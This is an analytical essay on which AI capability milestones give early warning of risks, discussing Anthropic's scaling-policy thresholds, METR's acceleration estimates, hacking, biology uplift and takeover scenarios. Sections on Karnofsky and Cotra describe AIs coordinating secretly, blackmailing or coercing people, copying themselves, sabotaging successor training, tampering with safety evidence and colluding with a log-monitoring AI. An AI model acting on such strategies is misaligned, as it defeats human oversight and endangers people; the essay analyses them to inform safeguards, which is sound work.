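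### AI research is remote work

AI researchers read papers, write code, run experiments in data centres, and discuss the results. They could do nearly all of this from home, so an AI that had mastered remote work could also do AI research. It could then help design a successor that was better at research, which could design a better one still, a process known as recursive self-improvement. This might produce extremely capable AI before robots can do physical work such as plumbing, in which case a milestone that included physical work would come too late to serve as a warning.

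In the discussion that followed the 2023 debate on timelines, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that four events would happen in this order:

1. AI can do 99% of the tasks that people could do remotely in 2023.
2. AI can overpower humanity.
3. AI can do 99% of all the tasks people did in 2023.
4. AI has actually taken over 99% of those tasks.

Kokotajlo reasoned that an AI would probably have to be a general-purpose agent capable of difficult, original research to overpower humanity, and he assumed that such an agent could also do the remote tasks. He thought it probably wouldn't need the sophisticated robots required for non-remote tasks, and that AIs wouldn't have to replace workers throughout the economy first. But he thought hostile AIs working together might wait until they no longer needed people before killing them.

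If he is right, 99% of remote tasks is a better warning threshold than 99% of all tasks, because AI could already overpower us by the time it reached the second. But it is still a poor one, because he expected AI to gain all three abilities in the same year, possibly in the same month, and most legislatures need longer than that to pass a law.

The weakest step is inferring that an AI capable of original research could also do almost all remote tasks. A person who can do original research can usually learn a travel agent's job, but AI's abilities are much less even. By 2026 models had solved famous open problems in mathematics but still failed to transcribe music. An AI might therefore become capable of dangerous research while it was still bad at much remote work, and the restricted milestone would then come too late to serve as a warning.

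Kokotajlo's argument also assumes that thinking is what limits research. AI experiments run on chips, and manual workers build the chip factories, data centres and power stations. If researchers soon had more ideas than the available chips could test, automating their work would bring one large gain and then a slowdown, much as weak links limit growth in Jones and Tonetti's account of the whole economy.

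Research could also stall on remote work. Anthropic's researchers have increased their code output eightfold, and in July METR (2026) gave two possible explanations. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster while extra code adds little, because code is a poor substitute for the rest of research (an elasticity of substitution below about 0.5). Or AI may have sped up coding much less, and each extra piece of code adds a lot. If the speed-up is 23-fold, other bottlenecks already limit the researchers, and even better coding won't help them much. An AI could then be excellent at programming, the remote job that tests cover best, without speeding up AI research very much.

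### Anthropic's thresholds for AI research

Since 2023, Anthropic has been trying to turn concerns like these into rules through its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that lists levels of AI ability and the safeguards each one calls for. The first version had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly an AI's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running there. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded that threshold to a checkpoint for further testing and added a new threshold for AI research.

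Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set the new threshold at AI that could take over the whole job of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher" at the company, or that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The first condition is a restricted milestone that covers one job, includes only remote work, and requires full automation. Anthropic also chose an easier test to run, assuming that a model couldn't replace the researcher as long as it couldn't do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

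In March 2025 Anthropic split the two halves into separate thresholds, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 (R&D is research and development). AI R&D-4 was the remote-only researcher. Reaching it would require Anthropic to protect its models against theft by criminals and other non-state groups, and to make a written case that the models weren't pursuing dangerous goals of their own. AI R&D-5 was the dramatic acceleration, and it required protection against theft by governments too. Anthropic defined this acceleration as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. It put the average at a 35-fold yearly increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so the threshold was an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

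The remote-researcher threshold, AI R&D-4, was hard to test for. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the company published a complete rewrite of the policy.

The remote-only researcher doesn't appear in the current threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation.

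Anthropic defines the doubling as making as much progress in one year as two years would have brought at the old pace. If effective computing power used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't be enough, because that doesn't necessarily double progress. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, explains much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

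Under the July version, Anthropic also would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It wants to reserve the threshold for the start of dramatic self-improvement, though it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### "Observe or expect"

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the doubling counts if Anthropic observes or expects it.

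The wording makes sense for an alarm because a benchmark can reveal faster progress only after researchers have built the better models, so a company that waits for the benchmark will act late. Zinner notes that Anthropic had already acknowledged that it once identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, states that Anthropic doesn't think the model has met the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain. The model also doesn't seem close to replacing the whole research staff. The card and the filing are compatible, since the card is about one model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

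This is the best evidence that 99% of remote jobs is too broad a milestone. Anthropic reached its alarm threshold for AI research in the same month that its Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index and met Epoch AI's employee standard on none of 11 tasks. Even Anthropic's own test of replacing researchers would not have been met. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, had already warned that AI could speed research up a great deal before it could do all of it, so a threshold set at full automation could be reached too late.

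The main weakness of this evidence is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. The filing gives no date, no size for the expected acceleration and no list of the future models concerned. Companies also have a legal reason to list risks broadly for investors. A warning based on a forecast can come early enough to be useful, but relying on it requires trusting whoever made the forecast.

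### METR's assessment of the pace

Five days before the filing, METR had published an outside estimate. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team worked on it for 11 weeks between August and October. They studied internal results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

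They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which partly answers the worry about chips. Physical work may eventually limit AI research, but it doesn't seem to now.

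The estimate is uncertain enough to fall on either side of the threshold. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. It also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, a qualification that news reports tended to omit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

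According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) drew a stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is indeed naive, because if the true figure is 1.1, there is hardly a trend to extrapolate, and if it is 2.9, Anthropic passed its threshold some time ago.

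METR and Anthropic also disagreed about Anthropic's models that summer. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives the reviewers' view that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they hadn't. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

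That last judgement is consistent with the threshold working as an alarm, which should go off while the risk is still low. The threshold would have failed if METR had found that the risk was high but the threshold had not been crossed.

### Hacking before office work

Hacking needs no physical work either, and AI has become good at it sooner than at most office jobs. In 2025 METR reported that language models didn't yet reliably solve professional-level hacking challenges. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident METR later investigated. At the time, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index was completing about 16% of the benchmark's projects.

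A percentage of remote work can't reveal this, because it averages over jobs that have nothing to do with danger. Suppose there are 100 remote jobs of equal weight, and that one of them is AI research and another is breaking into computer systems to test their security. An AI that can do only those two has a coverage of 2%. An AI that can do the other 98, from bookkeeping to travel booking, has a coverage of 98%. The AI that scores 2% is the one to worry about. (No real AI would be so lopsided, since skill at programming helps with a lot of other work. But real models are lopsided enough for the problem to matter.)

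The high thresholds that forecasters favour make the milestone a worse guide to risk. The last few per cent of remote jobs to be automated probably include therapy, delicate negotiations and work that depends on knowing a particular firm, none of which a hacker needs. METR accepts that biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks could appear in a lesser form before AGI does.

Hacking ability is less clearly a catastrophic risk. Attackers can shut down a hospital's computers or a power grid, but people can usually repair both, and defenders can use the same AI to find the holes first. Anthropic seems to have taken a similar view. Its 2024 and 2025 policies listed destructive cyberattacks as something to keep assessing, without setting a threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the company's August 2026 report still left hacking out of its core threats. He understands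 the argument that hacking isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks a company has to deal with it in practice.

His objection seems right, partly because hacking can increase the other risks. An AI that can break into computers can steal money, copy itself to machines its owners don't control, or interfere with the systems that monitor it. So even someone who worries only about takeover has a reason to test hacking separately, before AI learns the rest of remote work.

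### Laboratory skill

Biological weapons are the clearest example of a danger that depends on physical work. An AI can explain a laboratory procedure, but somebody has to carry it out, and beginners fail for reasons they often can't identify.

Models were good at the written part early. METR cites OpenAI tests in which raters preferred a model's plans for chemical and biological weapons to experts' plans 72% of the time. That figure alone would suggest the danger had already arrived.

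*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use the AI models of mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

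But we can't conclude that AI gave no help, because each completion rate represents only four or five people. By a rough calculation, AI's true effect could have been anywhere from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six, which would have nearly doubled the completion rate. The novices with AI also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, though that could be chance.

The result also dates quickly, because the trial tested models from the summer of 2025. AI has since become much better at remote work, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen from 2.5% to 41.3%. Some of that improvement should carry over to the laboratory. For example, a newer model may be better at working out from a photograph why an experiment failed, which a novice can't do. But some of it may not, because steady hands come from practice, which better advice doesn't replace. We can't tell from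 the 2025 trial how much carries over. Researchers should repeat it with each new generation of models, with more participants and enough time for a fair number of them to finish.

The need for laboratory skill also holds back only people who lack it. Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers AI that significantly helps people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree. The other covers AI that a well-funded team could use in place of one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Such a team already has trained laboratory staff and lacks only the specialist's expertise, which an AI without a body can supply.

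How well the restricted milestone tracks risk depends on the threat. A lone novice could still fail after AI had mastered all remote work, so the milestone could come early as a warning. For the well-funded team, it would probably come late, because an AI can replace a specialist in one field without being able to do all remote work.

### Taking over with other people's hands

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* that AIs could overpower humanity even without bodies. His argument relies mostly on how many AIs there could be, and doesn't assume that they are much cleverer than people.

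Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. For example, if training took 10^30 operations and each copy needed 10^14 operations per second, the computers could support 10^16 seconds of work, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. The estimate depends on both inputs. If training took 10^27 operations instead, the same computers could run about 300,000 copies for a year.

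The copies have no hands, but Karnofsky argues that if they shared a goal that people would oppose, and cooperated, they could recruit humans to help them. They could do this by paying, persuading or blackmailing people, or by promising to treat them well once AIs are in charge. These allies could rent servers and buy buildings in their own names, giving the AIs a base that legally belonged to humans and that the authorities would struggle to identify.

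The AIs in his argument can do about what a capable person can do online, so they are close to those a restricted milestone describes. If his argument works, the danger doesn't start with physical ability, and it is correct to leave that ability out of the definition.

Recruiting people is one of the more believable steps. People already do jobs for clients they have never met, and METR cites research in which model-written text persuaded people better than human-written text, though it notes that reaching an audience may be harder than persuading it. The weakest step is the secret coordination, in which hundreds of thousands of copies would have to work together against their owners without any of them revealing the plan, even by accident. AI companies can read much of what their models do. Anthropic plans to log all critical activity in its AI development and have AI search the logs for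 threats from insiders, including AI systems. That works only if the AI searching the logs isn't part of the plot, and it would be one of Karnofsky's copies if the company used the same model for the search as for the work being logged.

A takeover could also happen before AI can do most remote jobs. One threshold in Anthropic's current policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive. The concern is sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how the company trains its successors or tamper with the evidence about its own safety. Access matters more here than breadth, so an AI that does a tenth of all remote work, including training the next model, is better placed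 to cause harm than one that does half of all remote work, but only in call centres.

### Extinction and self-sufficient AI

Karnofsky's AIs would still need people to mine copper and repair power lines. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra set out the milestone of self-sufficient AI, which AIs reach when they no longer need people.

Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because it is directly linked to extinction. If AIs killed everyone before they could maintain themselves, they would eventually stop running too, because nobody would replace their worn-out chips or repair the grid. So AIs that want to survive have to become self-sufficient before they wipe us out. The restricted milestone is almost no help in judging how close they are to that, since it deliberately ignores the robots, mines and chip factories that self-sufficiency depends on.

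Cotra's milestone depends on work that has been automated, whereas most restricted definitions count work that could be automated. She imagines AI that could run power stations with robots while people still do the building and maintenance. If everyone died, those AIs might not be able to build the robots in time to save the grid. She thinks the distinction matters little in practice because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate, and she doubts that practical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. This is one of her main disagreements with Timothy B. Lee, who expects robots to spread slowly.

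Her argument assumes that the AIs want to survive and plan competently. An AI that didn't care about its own future, or that misjudged how much it needed people, could cause extinction without being able to survive it. A person could also cause extinction by using AI to make a weapon. Killing everyone is extremely hard in all of these cases, but the AIs would need to be self-sufficient only if they were to get rid of us deliberately and carry on.

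Cotra accepts that AIs might take over and keep control while people still did essential physical jobs, perhaps after manipulating or coercing some of those people into building what the AIs needed. She writes that we shouldn't wait for obvious self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place.

How safe people would be in the meantime depends partly on how many of them the AIs needed, and Cotra and Lee disagree widely about that number. Cotra asked Lee whether a thousand people doing unskilled work might be enough, with AI directing them through cameras and earpieces. Lee guessed tens of millions, because jobs such as mining, logging and climbing telephone poles are scattered across the world. If robots could do only 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there in person to do the rest.

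Lee thinks tens of millions of workers in different countries would be hard to coerce and would refuse to cooperate. If so, people would keep considerable bargaining power long after AI had mastered remote work. But occupying armies have often ruled populations whose labour they depended on, so being needed protects people better against being killed than against losing control. An AI that reached the restricted milestone years before robots became capable could have a motive to keep us alive and under its control.

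Cotra's idea can still give an earlier warning if we work backwards from it. She suggests asking how a hostile AI would become self-sufficient, and then watching for the first steps. If an AI system tried to get chips, money or control over a power supply without permission, that would be a sign long before the robots were ready.

### The earliest warning for each risk

The table gives a judgement for each risk, based on the evidence and arguments above. The last column assumes the restricted milestone is the demanding one from the 2023 debate, 99% of fully remote jobs. A lower threshold would be reached earlier in every row, but it would still be an average over jobs mostly unrelated to the risk.

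| Risk | Physical work it needs | Milestone that warns earliest | 99% of remote jobs as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | None in the research itself, though chips and power may limit it later | Signs that AI is about to double the pace of AI progress | Late |
| Cyberattack | None | AI breaks into well-defended systems in realistic tests | Late |
| Biological weapon made by a novice | Skilled laboratory work | AI clearly raises novices' success in repeated laboratory trials | Possibly early, because it doesn't measure laboratory skill |
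| Biological weapon made by a well-funded team | Laboratory work that the team can already do | AI can replace a world-leading specialist | Probably late |
| AI takeover | Some, which recruited or coerced people could do | AI with wide access inside an AI company can deceive the people overseeing it | Late, or early by a year at most if Kokotajlo is right |
| Extinction caused by AIs that intend to survive it | Nearly all the work of keeping AI running | AI systems take unauthorised steps towards controlling their own chips, power and robots | Early, by anything from months to decades |
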